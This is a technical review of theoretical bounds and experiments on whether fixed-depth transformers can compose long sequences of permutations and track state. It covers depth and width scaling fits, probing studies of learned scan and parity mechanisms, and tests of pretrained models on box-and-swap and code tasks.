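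The theorem states that an L-layer decoder fails on a prompt of n tokens whenever Hdp ≤ n^(2^−4L). At 32 layers the exponent is 2^−128. If the model has 32 heads with 128 coordinates each and 16 bits per coordinate, Hdp is 65,536, and the formula guarantees failure only when n has at least about 1.6 × 10^39 digits. The detailed parameters in the proof reduce this to about 3 × 10^31 digits. For 80 layers and 64 heads, they give about 4 × 10^75 digits. Even for two layers with 32 heads, the theorem guarantees failure only at about 10^674 tokens or more. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so the theorem rules out no verifier that anyone could build.

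One extra layer can greatly reduce the width a decoder needs as n grows. With L layers, the width has to grow like a power of n. With L + 1 layers, it only has to grow like a power of log n, because the decoder can look up one function per layer.

The theorem also doesn't apply to S5. Its task has only L steps and is hard because the tables are enormous, whereas an S5 update is a table with five entries. The proof method can't give a realistic length for S5 either, because it assumes the feedforward network can compute any function. Each position can then fetch 32 permutations with 32 heads and multiply them in a single layer, so two layers cover 1,024 updates and 32 layers cover 32^32, about 10^48. Proving a useful bound for S5 requires limiting what the feedforward network can compute.

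For encoders, in which tokens attend in both directions, Chen and colleagues explain why a similar bound would be very hard to prove. An encoder with 6L layers can simulate any depth-L circuit whose gates depend only on how many of their inputs are 1. If 18-layer encoders needed a width of n^ε for some task, depth-3 circuits of this type would need more than linearly many wires, and nobody has been able to prove that. (This version of the argument lets the weights differ from position to position.)

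Work from 2026 has extended the method without making the lengths realistic. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) applies it to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less computation, and uses prompts of up to (Hdp)^(4·16^L) tokens. In *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026) use a polynomially weaker version of the bound of Chen and colleagues to compare transformers with quantum circuits. They observe that almost all known lower bounds on transformer width come from communication arguments. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) has a much better bound, but only for one layer. To choose the next node in a depth-first search of N nodes, a single layer must deliver on the order of N² bits to one position, while two layers can do it with about N log N bits each.

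*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) takes a different approach and proves small limits for transformers that round to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. With k layers, these transformers can recognise strings made of k + 2 alternating blocks of a's and b's, but not k + 3, so a 32-layer model of this type can handle 34 blocks but not 35.

Results from their trained models roughly matched this. On strings with four blocks, accuracy was 22% with one layer and 100% with two. On twelve blocks, accuracy was only 62% with ten layers, although by the theorem ten layers can be enough.

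This limit is on the number of blocks, and the blocks can be arbitrarily long. For any weights, the model fails on some string, but the theorem doesn't bound that string's length. The task is also easy for a model that has access to the order of neighbouring letters, since it only has to count the changes between letters. Yang and colleagues prove that extra depth also helps models with common position encodings, but none of their results concerns S5.

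### Polynomial width at fixed depth

Merrill and Sabharwal's result that fixed-depth transformers of polynomial width stay in TC0 also covers models that change with the input length n. The number of blank tokens after the input can grow polynomially too, and the weights can differ for every n, as long as a machine with logarithmic memory can compute them. In the proof, a threshold circuit contains the weights as constants and simulates each layer, which makes the circuit larger but keeps its depth constant.

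If TC0 ≠ NC1, then a fixed-depth model of this kind needs a width that grows faster than every polynomial to solve S5 at all lengths. This growth can be slow at first. The earlier estimate for 32 layers used six rounds of four layers and one feedforward unit for every route. The next table extends it to more blocks per round.

| Blocks per round | Feedforward units for the routes | Updates covered |
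|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 | 64 |
| 5 | 15,625 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 49 million | 1 million |
| 16 | 763 billion | 16.8 million |
| 32 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.1 billion |

The width in this table eventually outgrows every polynomial, but it stays below n² until n passes 100 million. Widths measured at a few lengths therefore can't confirm or refute the theorem, since some polynomial fits any finite set of them. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the necessary growth as exponential, which matches their measurements at six layers, but the theorem doesn't imply exponential growth. With a fixed number of rounds, the width of the construction in the table grows more slowly than an exponential.

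### What a useful lower bound would state

A bound with realistic numbers already exists for a single layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers the task of computing f(g(x)) from a prompt that describes two functions f and g on n elements. Describing f takes n log n bits, but a layer with H heads, d coordinates per head and p-bit numbers can pass only H(d+1)p bits to the position that answers. If that is R bits too few, the layer answers wrongly with probability at least R/(3n log n) when f is random. With 32 heads, 128 coordinates per head and 16-bit numbers, the layer can pass 66,048 bits. It must therefore make errors once n exceeds about 5,300, and at n = 10,000 it is wrong at least about 17% of the time.

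A comparable result for S5 might state that, whatever its weights, no 32-layer decoder with 32 heads, vectors of 4,096 coordinates, a feedforward width of 11,000 and 16-bit numbers multiplies 10,000 random permutations correctly more than 60% of the time. The result must specify the feedforward width because two layers with an unlimited feedforward network can already multiply 1,024 permutations. It must also specify the position codes, as the alternating blocks show. It needs an error rate because otherwise it could be true just because the decoder fails on a single list that no verifier will ever meet. It must also give the length as an explicit number of updates, with every constant worked out, because a bound of "order log n" layers is compatible with failure at 64 updates or at four billion.

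## Experiments on models trained to compose permutations

Even without a proved bound, experiments can measure the longest input that a model trained by gradient descent handles. In the experiments below, researchers trained small networks from scratch only on group products, with one token per update. The inputs contain no text, so a failure can't come from misreading it.

### Three groups of 60 elements

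In 2024, Merrill and colleagues trained models on A5 and, as a control that most later work lacks, on two solvable groups of the same size. The order of updates matters in the first, A4 × Z5, whose elements pair an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5, but not in the second, Z60 (addition modulo 60).

Transformers and state-space models needed more layers to learn to compose longer sequences of permutations. A simple recurrent network, which updates a stored state one element at a time, needed only one layer. The theory would predict these results only for A5.

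But the transformers and state-space models also struggled, compared with the recurrent network, on problems easier than A5, which in this design means a solvable group. NC1-hardness can't be the reason there, because the word problem of every solvable group lies in TC0. (Merrill and colleagues note that nobody knows whether transformers can express a solution to these easier problems.)

A likely explanation is that an associative scan takes the same number of rounds whatever the group. If training leads a model to something like a scan, the number of layers it needs will grow with length for both A4 × Z5 and A5, even though a constant-depth method may exist for A4 × Z5 and probably doesn't for A5. Growing depth is then evidence about the method that training finds. To attribute the growth to NC1-hardness, an experiment would have to show that the required depth levels off for the solvable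 groups but keeps growing for A5.

### Depth, width and length in 2025

In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal measured how long a sequence a model of a given depth can handle. They trained ordinary transformers, with separate weights in every layer, on 100 million A5 sequences of varying lengths up to 1,024. At every position, the model had to output the product of all elements so far. One series of models had a width of 512 and 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 or 24 layers. The other had six layers and a width of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024.

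They then measured accuracy separately at each position from 1 to 1,024. A model's effective length is the last position at which its accuracy on validation sequences was at least 95%. Where they had trained several models of the same size from different random seeds, they kept the best one. This is reasonable for estimating what a model of a given size can do, but it tends to overestimate what a developer would get from a single run.

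With d for the number of layers, w for the width and n for the effective length, the two fits are:

- d = 4.8 log2 n − 15.8 at width 512, with r² = 0.93
- n = 7.2 log2 w − 41.7 at six layers, with r² = 0.98

(r² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.) The two series share one model size, six layers at width 512, for which the lines give nearly the same value, 23.3 elements in the first series and 23.1 in the second.

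Quadrupling the number of layers from 6 to 24 raises the fitted length from 23 to about 310, a factor of 13. Increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 raises it from 9 to 30, a factor of 3.5, and requires about 64 times as many weights, because the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width. For this task, adding layers is a much better use of extra parameters than adding width.

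The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling lies between the constructions' 4 and 8, and Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that the models learned something comparable to the construction but slightly more wasteful. However, the constant term is −15.8 in the fit and +5 in the theorem, a difference of about 21 layers. At 24 layers the theorem guarantees only 16 updates, while the trained models handled around 310. If both lines continued unchanged, the trained models would stay ahead of the guarantee up to about 109 layers. It is therefore hard to take the measured slope as a sign that the models run this particular construction, since they did far better than it allows at every depth tested.

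The trained models also did far worse than the best known construction. The scheme of Liu and colleagues needs one more layer each time the number of updates doubles, so 24 layers cover 16.8 million updates, though it uses a transformer without residual connections.

A six-layer model that reaches 23 elements has used an average of about 1.3 layers for each doubling of length, while a 24-layer model that reaches 310 has used 2.9. Each later layer therefore adds a smaller fraction of a doubling than each early one. The slope of 4.8 is the number of layers needed for the next doubling, not the average over all of them.

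### How far the line can be extended

The verifiers people use have more than 24 layers, the depth of the deepest model in the series, so estimates for them are extrapolations. Extending the line gives about 1,000 updates at 32 layers and about a million at 80. The first estimate is for a model a third deeper than any tested. The second is for a model more than three times as deep, and for sequences a thousand times longer than any in the training data.

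Even if the straight line is right, seven points don't determine its slope very precisely. If each depth is treated as one independent measurement, an r² of 0.93 gives a 95% range of roughly 440 to 2,300 updates at 32 layers and roughly 50,000 to 20 million at 80 layers.

The line may also have the wrong shape. Even if the seven measurements had fallen exactly on it, a power law with length proportional to d^1.86 would fit them with an r² of 0.96. The real measurements scatter more than that around the published line, so they can't distinguish the two shapes on their own. The next table compares the two shapes. Its last column is calculated from the published line, not fitted to the original data.

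| Layers | Guaranteed at 4 layers per doubling | Published fit | Power law through the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 23 | 18 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 | 67 |
| 24 | 16 | 310 | 240 |
| 32 | 64 | 1,000 | 420 |
| 80 | 262,144 | 1 million | 2,300 |

The last two columns hardly differ within the tested range, but at 80 layers they differ by a factor of more than 400. The theory favours the exponential shape, since a scan gains a constant factor per round, but it describes the best possible weights, and gradient descent may not keep finding those as models get deeper. For a 32-layer model given the same kind of training, the fit supports an estimate of several hundred to a couple of thousand. I would not use it to quote a number for an 80-layer model.

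The width fit has the same weakness, since it rests on only four points. Merrill and Sabharwal read it as showing that width must grow exponentially with length. But a power law, n proportional to w^0.59, fits four points taken exactly from their line with an r² of 0.97, and under that law the necessary width grows only polynomially. The two fits differ greatly outside the tested range. For 310 elements with six layers, the published fit gives a necessary width of about 7 × 10^14, and the power law gives about 46,000.

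None of the experiments in this series varied depth and width together, so the effect of width on a deep model is unknown. OLMo 7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 coordinates, eight times the width of the models in the depth series. At six layers, the fit gives 45 elements at OLMo's width and 23 at the smaller width. If the extra width adds the same 22 elements at any depth, the estimate for 32 layers stays near 1,000. If it roughly doubles the length at any depth, the estimate rises to about 1,900.

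The depth series also has no solvable control, since all of its models were trained on A5. Transformers may need the 4.8 layers per doubling because the group is non-solvable, or they may need them to combine long sequences of any kind. The 2024 results make the second explanation quite plausible.

### Much shorter lengths in 2026

Two later papers report lengths that seem incompatible with these. In both, the transformers were baselines for a rival architecture, so the researchers had less reason to get the best possible performance from them.

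The S5 baseline in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* had two layers, a width of 256 and about two million parameters. The input was a random starting arrangement followed by up to 16 permutations, drawn from a fixed set of 12 that generates all of S5. As in the 2025 experiments, the loss was computed on the model's prediction of the state at every position. The score was the share of correct final answers on 2,000 unseen sequences per length, averaged over three seeds.

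After 40,000 training steps of 512 sequences each, this model solved lengths up to six. It can't have done so by memorising, because there are about 358 million inputs of length six and it had seen fewer than 1% of them. It failed at length 12, where the paper variously describes its accuracy as chance (below 1%), 3% and about 10%, all too low to be useful to a verifier.

The paper tests whether undertraining explains the failures by comparing four training budgets, the largest of 200,000 steps. Accuracy stopped improving after 100,000 steps, and at length 16 and beyond, every seed stayed at chance at every budget. A network of the same depth that fed its output back in at each step solved every length in the training range, so the task was learnable at this size.

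The other baselines come from *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, preprint, November 2026), which proposes a theory of neural circuits and tests a machine built on it against standard networks. He and Wu trained transformers of width 128, with two and six layers, on 10,000 random strings of length 1 to 40, in which the updates were the identity, one swap and one cycle of all five objects. They also trained an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, and a looped transformer, which applies a single block of weights repeatedly, either once per symbol or once per eight symbols.

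A string counted as correct only if the model gave the right product at every position. The next table has the percentage of correct strings at length 40, the longest in training, averaged over five seeds. S3 is the group of all permutations of three objects.

| Group | 2 layers | 6 layers | Looped, once per 8 symbols | Looped, once per symbol | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 14.8 | 100.0 |
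| Addition modulo 5 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 73.6 | 100.0 |
| S3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| S5 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 68.2 | 99.9 |

The fixed-depth transformers failed on most or all S5 strings within their training range. At lengths 100, 500 and 1,000, no transformer of any kind got any S5 string right. The LSTM's accuracy fell slowly, to 85.8% at length 1,000.

In the table, S5 is the six-layer model's second-best task, but it would be the worst if NC1-hardness caused these failures. The same model got 1% of parity strings and only 0.4% of S3 strings right, although both tasks belong to solvable groups. Solvable groups also served as the control in 2024, but the result here is starker.

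### What accounts for the gap

Effective lengths of 310 in one paper and six in another sound like a contradiction. The designs differ in almost every respect.

| | Merrill and Sabharwal | *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* | He and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A5 | S5, 12 different updates | S5, 3 different updates |
| Layers | 6 to 24 | 2 | 2 and 6 |
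| Width | 128 to 1,024 | 256 | 128 |
| Training sequences | 100 million | 2.6 to 102 million | 10,000 |
| Training lengths | up to 1,024 | 1 to 16 | 1 to 40 |
| Labels | every position | every position | every position |
| Score | 95% at a position | final answer | whole string |
| Seeds | best | mean of three | mean of five |

Model size explains most of the gap. Extending the 2025 depth fit to two layers gives about 13 elements at a width of 512. At six layers, halving the width reduces the fitted length by about 30%, and the same reduction at two layers gives nine elements. The measured length was six, and accuracy was already collapsing by 12. For six layers at a width of 128, the fit gives nine elements, well below the 40 at which He and Wu began testing. The fit is unreliable at very small depths (it still gives ten elements at zero layers), and the experiments use different groups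 and updates. Still, someone with only the 2025 results would have expected both baselines to fail about where they did.

The trained two-layer model did slightly better than the known explicit constructions. Two layers that each merge two blocks cover four permutations. Merging three blocks by following routes takes 625 feedforward units, more than the network's 512. Yet the model composed six permutations and a starting arrangement. At 24 layers, however, training falls short of the best known construction by a factor of 50,000.

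The two-layer model's largest data budget was 102 million sequences, about as many as in 2025. The sequences were much shorter, averaging about six permutations, so the model saw far fewer labels in total. Still, the last doubling of the budget changed nothing, which suggests that more of the same data wouldn't have helped.

In He and Wu's experiment, the training data is a much more likely cause of the transformers' errors. The training set did contain enough information. There are only 360 combinations of a current state and an update, and 10,000 strings contain around 200,000 labelled steps, so each combination occurs hundreds of times. He and Wu's machine, which records the steps that occur in training and applies them one after another, makes no errors at any length. The LSTM also learned nearly everything it needed from the data. But the transformers had to learn how to combine whole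 blocks of updates, and training on single steps teaches that only indirectly.

The scoring makes He and Wu's numbers look worse than they would under the 2025 criterion. A model that is right 95% of the time at each of 40 positions, with independent errors, gets 12.9% of whole strings right. The six-layer model scored 14.3%. Real errors probably cluster towards the end of a string, so this score doesn't show whether the model would have passed the 95% test at position 40. The score is also a mean over five seeds. It could come from one seed at 71.5% and four at zero, in which case the best-seed rule would report 71.5%. Averaging can't explain the two-layer model's result, because that model got no strings right in any seed.

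Lack of depth can't explain why the looped models fail at length 1,000. When the block is applied once per eight symbols, it runs 13 times at length 100 and 125 times at length 1,000, while a scan that merges pairs needs only seven rounds at length 100 and ten at length 1,000. When the block is applied once per symbol, it has enough passes to process the updates one at a time. The models got nothing right at length 1,000 because they were trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols and did not learn a procedure that carries over to longer ones. Merrill and Sabharwal trained on lengths up to 1,024, so their experiment didn't test for this kind of failure. A model can have an effective length of 300 when tested on lengths it trained on and still fail on strings slightly longer than those.

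### What a depth can express and what training finds

A training run may fail because no weights for a model of that size solve the task, or because such weights exist but training did not find them. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, offer a way to measure the second effect. They fixed the model and searched for the smallest training set with which it succeeds.

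Their transformer had six layers and a width of 256, and their main task was addition modulo m, with m from 2 to 100 and maximum lengths from 5 to 30. For each training set size, they tried three learning rates and five seeds, and counted a success if any of the 15 runs reached a validation loss of 0.0001. Training and test sequences came from the same distribution, so the models were never tested on unfamiliar lengths. The study took over 200,000 training runs.

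The experiments on sums compared three kinds of supervision. Under outcome supervision, the model sees a sequence and is trained to output only the final sum. Under aligned supervision, it must output the running sum at each position in one pass, as in the permutation experiments above. Under the third kind, written reasoning, it reads the whole sequence and then writes out the running sums one by one.

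For addition modulo 5 with sequences of up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed about two million examples with aligned labels, but only 1,700 with written reasoning. Training with aligned labels, the case that matters for fixed-depth verifiers, did succeed, so six layers are enough for this task. But someone who had stopped at 10,000 examples would have seen it fail and might well have blamed the depth. The number doesn't transfer directly to He and Wu's experiments, because the criterion here is stricter and the task isn't S5, but it suggests that 10,000 strings is a very small training set for a transformer.

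With outcome supervision, the transformers learned only the most trivial cases, those with very small moduli and lengths. Single-layer recurrent networks learned larger cases from far fewer examples.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the transformers' need for so much data to how they handle sequence length. A transformer can learn one fixed length fairly efficiently, but needs much more data to learn a range of lengths. In their analysis, training on one length did little to help with another and sometimes made it worse, as if the model were learning a separate solution for each length. Recurrent networks apply the same update rule at every step, so what they learn from short sequences carries over to longer ones. The degree to which a model shared what it learned between lengths also correlated strongly with its performance on lengths beyond its training data.

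That matters for the 2025 fit, because all of its models trained on the same number of sequences, whatever their depth. A deeper model can reach longer products, but if each new length needs its own examples, 100 million sequences may be too few to teach it the longest products its layers could handle. The slope of 4.8 would then reflect a shortage of data as well as the depth required, and deeper models might do better than the line with more training. Separating the two effects would require adding training sequences at each depth until accuracy stops improving, and only then adding layers. The two-layer experiment increased the training data at a fixed depth, while the 2025 experiment added layers with a fixed amount of data.

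A plateau like the one at two layers is the best experimental evidence of a depth limit in these papers. It does not prove the limit, because gradient descent may miss the same good weights in every seed and at every budget.

### From small trained models to a large pretrained verifier

The 2025 models with 24 or more layers and modest width learned to follow about 300 swaps. NC1-hardness therefore doesn't prevent a verifier of that depth from following 20 or 50, although it is commonly cited as the reason. If a large verifier fails at 20 swaps, the cause is its training, how it reads the text, or how it uses its layers, rather than how many layers it has.

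The success of these models at a given length doesn't show that a pretrained verifier would succeed at it. These models used all their capacity for one group, were trained on 100 million examples of it, and received the correct state at every position. A pretrained verifier has learned from ordinary text, in which long chains of permutations with the state given after each one must be rare. A developer who then trains it to accept or reject documents typically provides one label per document, and the six-layer transformers learned almost nothing from this kind of outcome supervision. A verifier may also use some of its layers to gather the tokens of each swap.

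However, a large verifier is wider and usually deeper than any model in these experiments, and pretraining may have taught it routines that a network trained from scratch has to learn. No experiment here measures how much this helps. The effective lengths of small models are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the effective length of a large one.

The scores don't translate directly to verifiers either. The small models had to name one of 60 or 120 permutations, which makes a collapse in accuracy easy to see, but a verifier only accepts or rejects. If it works out the true product 10% of the time and otherwise guesses, it is right on 55% of a balanced set of claims. Cues that correlate with the right verdict can raise its accuracy further, even if it doesn't track the permutations at all. A test of a verifier therefore needs claims that are wrong in only one late detail, and enough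 of them to distinguish 55% from 50%.

The 95% threshold is also lenient for checking work. At its effective length, a model gives a wrong product for up to one random sequence in 20. A check that needs every intermediate state, such as checking that each move in a game is legal, fails if any of them is wrong, so its usable length is shorter than the effective length. None of the published fits shows how much shorter, because they record where accuracy at a single position drops below 95%, not how often a model gets every position in a sequence right.

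## What the insides of trained models show

The length formulas assume that a model composes updates in a tree. If a 32-layer model instead applied one update per layer, it would run out of layers after 32 updates. Accuracy scores don't show which method a model uses, since two methods can succeed up to the same length. To tell them apart, researchers look at the vectors a trained model computes between its input and output.

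### Four methods and the traces they leave

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on one million sequences of 100 permutations, drawn from S3 or S5, and kept a tenth of the data for analysis. Their main model was Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers and was pretrained on general text. They also trained GPT-2 models and other sizes of Pythia, some of them from scratch. Every model had to output the running product at each position in a single pass.

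They examined the models with two techniques. One was probing, in which they trained simple, separate classifiers to read either the running product or its parity (even or odd) from the vectors at a given layer. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses information present in its activations. The researcher runs the model on one sequence of permutations, then on a copy with a different first permutation, which changes the final answer. During the second run, the researcher replaces the vectors at the first few positions of one layer with those from the first run. If the first run's answer returns, the model still depended on those positions at that layer for the effect of the first permutation.

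In a scan over eight updates, position 2 picks up this effect in round 1, position 4 gets it from position 2 in round 2, and position 8 gets it from position 4 in round 3. Restoring one position is therefore enough before the first round, but two are necessary after it and four after the second. With one update per layer, the number would grow by only one at each layer. Li and colleagues worked out such signatures for four methods:

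| Method | What a probe can read after l layers | Positions to restore after l layers |
|---|---|---|
| One update per layer | about the first l products | about l |
| Constant depth (possible for S3) | nothing up to a fixed layer, then every product | one up to a fixed layer, then all |
| Scan | the first 2^l products | 2^l |
| Parity, then scan | every parity after a few layers, and the first 2^l products | 2^l if both answers have the same parity; otherwise all, once the model has computed parity |

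### A scan, or parity followed by a scan

The trained models consistently matched one of the last two rows, for both S3 and S5. In the models that matched the plain scan, the share of products a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. Their attention also formed a tree, with later layers reaching back over wider gaps. The tree had redundant and crossing connections, which Li and colleagues suspect come from several overlapping trees. A scan for running products should have overlapping trees, because every position needs its own.

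The other models computed parity first. Some attention heads in their early layers attended almost exclusively to odd permutations, and counting those permutations gives the parity. The strongest such head favoured odd permutations at 90% of the tested lengths in an S3 model and 84% in an S5 model. No head in the plain scan models exceeded 6%. Parity cuts the possible answers for S5 from 120 to 60, and the model identifies the answer among those 60 by combining blocks.

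A constant-depth method exists for S3, but Li and colleagues found no model that used it for the whole problem. This supports the idea that the transformers in Merrill and colleagues' 2024 experiments struggled with solvable groups too because they learned a scan.

Small differences in training, sometimes only the order of the data, determined which of the two mechanisms a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly, while Pythia models tended towards the plain scan after pretraining and towards parity without it. Model size made little difference. Training models to predict parity alone first usually led them to keep the parity mechanism.

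The parity models learned in two stages, first the parity of all 100 products and then the products themselves. Marchetti and colleagues prove that two-layer networks without attention also learn a group in stages, one irreducible representation (a basic building block of the group's structure) at a time. Parity is the simplest non-trivial building block of both S3 and S5. The proof doesn't cover transformers, and the order of learning depends on how the input encodes the group, so this is only a possible explanation for the two stages.

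### About 100 updates with 12 layers

Accuracy was nearly perfect up to a certain length and then dropped steeply. Li and colleagues put the cutoff at the length where accuracy falls below 98%, which was generally close to the training length of 100. In the plain scan models, accuracy on parity and on the full product fell at the same length. In the parity models, accuracy on the full product fell first, so at some lengths the model still got the parity right but the full product wrong.

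The parity models also generalised less well overall. In one experiment, five GPT-2 models trained on the first 10 updates of each S3 sequence, then on 25, 50 and finally 100. After the 25-update stage, all five handled 25 updates. The two that learned the plain scan also generalised to 50, but the three that learned the parity mechanism did not.

A scan with one layer per round needs seven layers for 100 updates, and 12 layers would be enough for 4,096. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem uses four layers per doubling and guarantees only two updates with 12 layers. A 12-layer model that composes 100 permutations uses at most 1.8 layers per doubling, so its method must be more efficient than that construction. It also composes more than the 55 elements that the published depth fit gives for 12 layers. Pythia-160M's wider vectors, its pretraining, and training data that stopped at 100 updates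 could each have contributed to this difference.

The cutoff doesn't show how many updates 12 layers can handle. If each round took one layer, the model had five unused layers and failed beyond 100 because it had never trained on longer sequences. If each round took nearly two layers, the model was already close to the limit set by its depth. Training the same model on sequences of 1,000 permutations would help distinguish these cases.

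Li and colleagues stress that the signatures are necessary but not sufficient evidence for a method. A model that merged three blocks per round would also show exponential growth, and a model that combined a scan with memorised shortcuts might too. The evidence against one update per layer is much stronger, because 12 layers could not make 100 updates that way.

### When each state goes one layer deeper

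*The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, an essay by three researchers at Google DeepMind, explains why a model that does update its state step by step eventually runs out of layers. Each new state has to appear in a later layer than the previous state, so every update pushes the state deeper. Repeating a block of layers postpones this but doesn't prevent it.

The essay, citing Li and colleagues, accepts that a scan avoids the problem for some kinds of updates. It objects that the proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. But training did find them for permutations, at least up to about 100 updates.

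But even after a successful scan, according to the essay, early layers at later positions can't read a result that the model computed in a deep layer. In the essay's example, Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, then answered that Fred would probably find an ATM there. The essay attributes this kind of error to the model settling on the right meaning only in deep layers, too late for the early layers that process the next question. It bases this explanation on earlier experiments with Gemma 2 9B and notes that newer models make the error much less often.

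A verifier could have the same difficulty. If a 32-layer model does not finish computing the position in a game until layer 25, it has only seven layers left to check whether the next move is legal.

### Boxes and swaps in plain English

The evidence suggests that large pretrained models, which have mostly learned from ordinary text, do not use a scan. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B descriptions of seven boxes with objects in them, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects, and then a question about one box.

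The researchers trained probes on the last token before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, probes that predicted each mentioned object's location were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model therefore seems to work out the contents of one box when the question arrives, without keeping track of all seven. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the low score doesn't fully rule out that the model tracks all seven.

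Tang and colleagues also looked for earlier contents of the box in question. If the model updated the contents step by step across layers, these should have become readable in earlier layers than the final contents, but they didn't. This test alone wouldn't rule out a scan, because the last position in a scan combines blocks from the end backwards and need not hold the earlier states. But probes also failed to read the updated contents of the affected boxes at the instructions themselves, where a scan for running products would put them. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant instructions in parallel at the last token.

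They call the task fundamentally sequential, but their version is easier. Each instruction names the object it affects, so as long as every instruction is valid, an object's location depends only on the last instruction that mentions it. A model can look up that instruction without composing anything, much as it can find the last value a program assigned to a variable. The result therefore doesn't show how the same models would handle a list of swaps.

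It does show how a shortcut can fail a verifier. To process a removal, the models marked the object as gone, largely ignoring which box the instruction named. Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of error from this and wrote 300 tests for each. The percentages give how often the object wrongly disappeared:

| Test | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction removes an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
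| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 27% |
| An object is removed and later put back | 62% | 1% |

The first row is the most worrying for a verifier, which should detect instructions that can't be carried out. These errors occur with only one or two instructions, so running out of layers doesn't cause them.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a task closer to the ball problem. In their task, an instruction swaps the contents of two boxes without naming the objects. They tested four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, mainly with three boxes and one swap.

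After the swap, the models kept the original pairs rather than rewriting the contents of the boxes. Once the question named a box, they used the swap to redirect attention to the other box's object in the original description. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

A single swap leaves nothing to compose, so this experiment can't distinguish a scan from a step-by-step method. A model that handled 20 swaps by redirecting its attention 20 times in sequence would run into the depth limit that the DeepMind essay describes. Oh and Demberg leave longer series of swaps to future work.

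### How much depth pretrained models use

The formulas also assume that all layers are available for composing updates. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) suggests that this may not hold in practice. In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half changed the vectors much less than those in the first. Skipping a second-half layer at earlier tokens barely affected the computation at later tokens. These layers mostly refined the next-word probabilities, and the model did not use them more on problems with more reasoning steps.

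*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models of different sizes effectively use roughly the same share of their layers, and that this share doesn't rise on harder tasks.

If only the first half of the layers can compose updates, the guarantee at four layers per doubling falls from 64 updates to 4 for a 32-layer model, and from 262,144 to 256 for an 80-layer model. At one layer per doubling, the first 16 layers of the 32-layer model would still cover 65,536 updates. However, the second half may be idle only because ordinary text rarely requires it.

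Experiments on family relations partly support that reading. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked models how two people are related through a chain of 2 to 10 relations. In some of the larger pretrained models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. GPT-2 and Pythia models adapted their use of depth more clearly after training on the task, especially when the training did not try to preserve their general language abilities. Developers may therefore have to train a verifier specifically to use its layers for tracking. The experiment doesn't show whether the models combined the relations in a tree or one after another.

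### From permutations to code

A model that learns a scan for permutations may not use it when judging code. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for other tasks, and research on short Python programs gives two more reasons for caution.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared the layer at which a probe could read a program's result with the layer from which the model could use it. To test whether the model could use the result, they moved a layer's vector into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, then ran the remaining layers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gap averaged 10.7 layers, or 38% of the model's depth. Some of the gap may come from the artificial prompt, but a layer count based on probes can still understate how many layers a model needs before it can give a verdict.

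In another experiment, the same computation was written once as a loop and once as a list of separate statements. Probes could read the result at about the same depth in both versions, but the versions then differed in how the result became a usable answer. Two programs with identical updates can therefore require different processing in the later layers, which a formula based only on the number of updates would not capture.

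None of these studies looked for a scan in a large pretrained model processing a long program. A direct test would compare two copies of a program that repeatedly swaps values among five variables, with only the first swap changed in the second copy. If the model scans, the stretch of code that must be restored to recover the original answer should grow exponentially from layer to layer.

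## Tests of pretrained language models that answer at once

Small networks trained on little else can learn to track a hundred or more permutations in one forward pass, but large pretrained models that have to answer at once usually fail within ten updates. They fail even on solvable groups, sums and coin flips, where a fixed number of layers could in principle be enough at any length, so NC1-hardness can't explain those failures.

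Some models reason in writing without being asked, which makes it hard to test what they can do in a single pass. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, prescribed a fixed answer format, and GPT-4o still scored at least 90% on every task with up to ten updates. But the length of its replies rose with the number of updates, with a correlation of 0.85, close to the 0.91 they measured when they asked for reasoning. GPT-4o was probably working through the updates in writing, so its scores can't be taken as a measure of single-pass ability.

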